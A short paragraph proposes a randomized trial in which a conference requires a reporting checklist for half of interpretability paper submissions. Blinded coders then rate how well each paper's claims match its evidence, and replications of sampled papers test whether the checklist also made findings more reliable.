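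A conference could test a reporting rule for interpretability papers by requiring a checklist for a random half of submissions. Independent coders who don't know which papers used the checklist could then judge how well the wording of each paper's claims matches its evidence. Measuring whether the checklist also made findings more reliable would take longer, because other researchers would have to try to replicate a random sample from each group.
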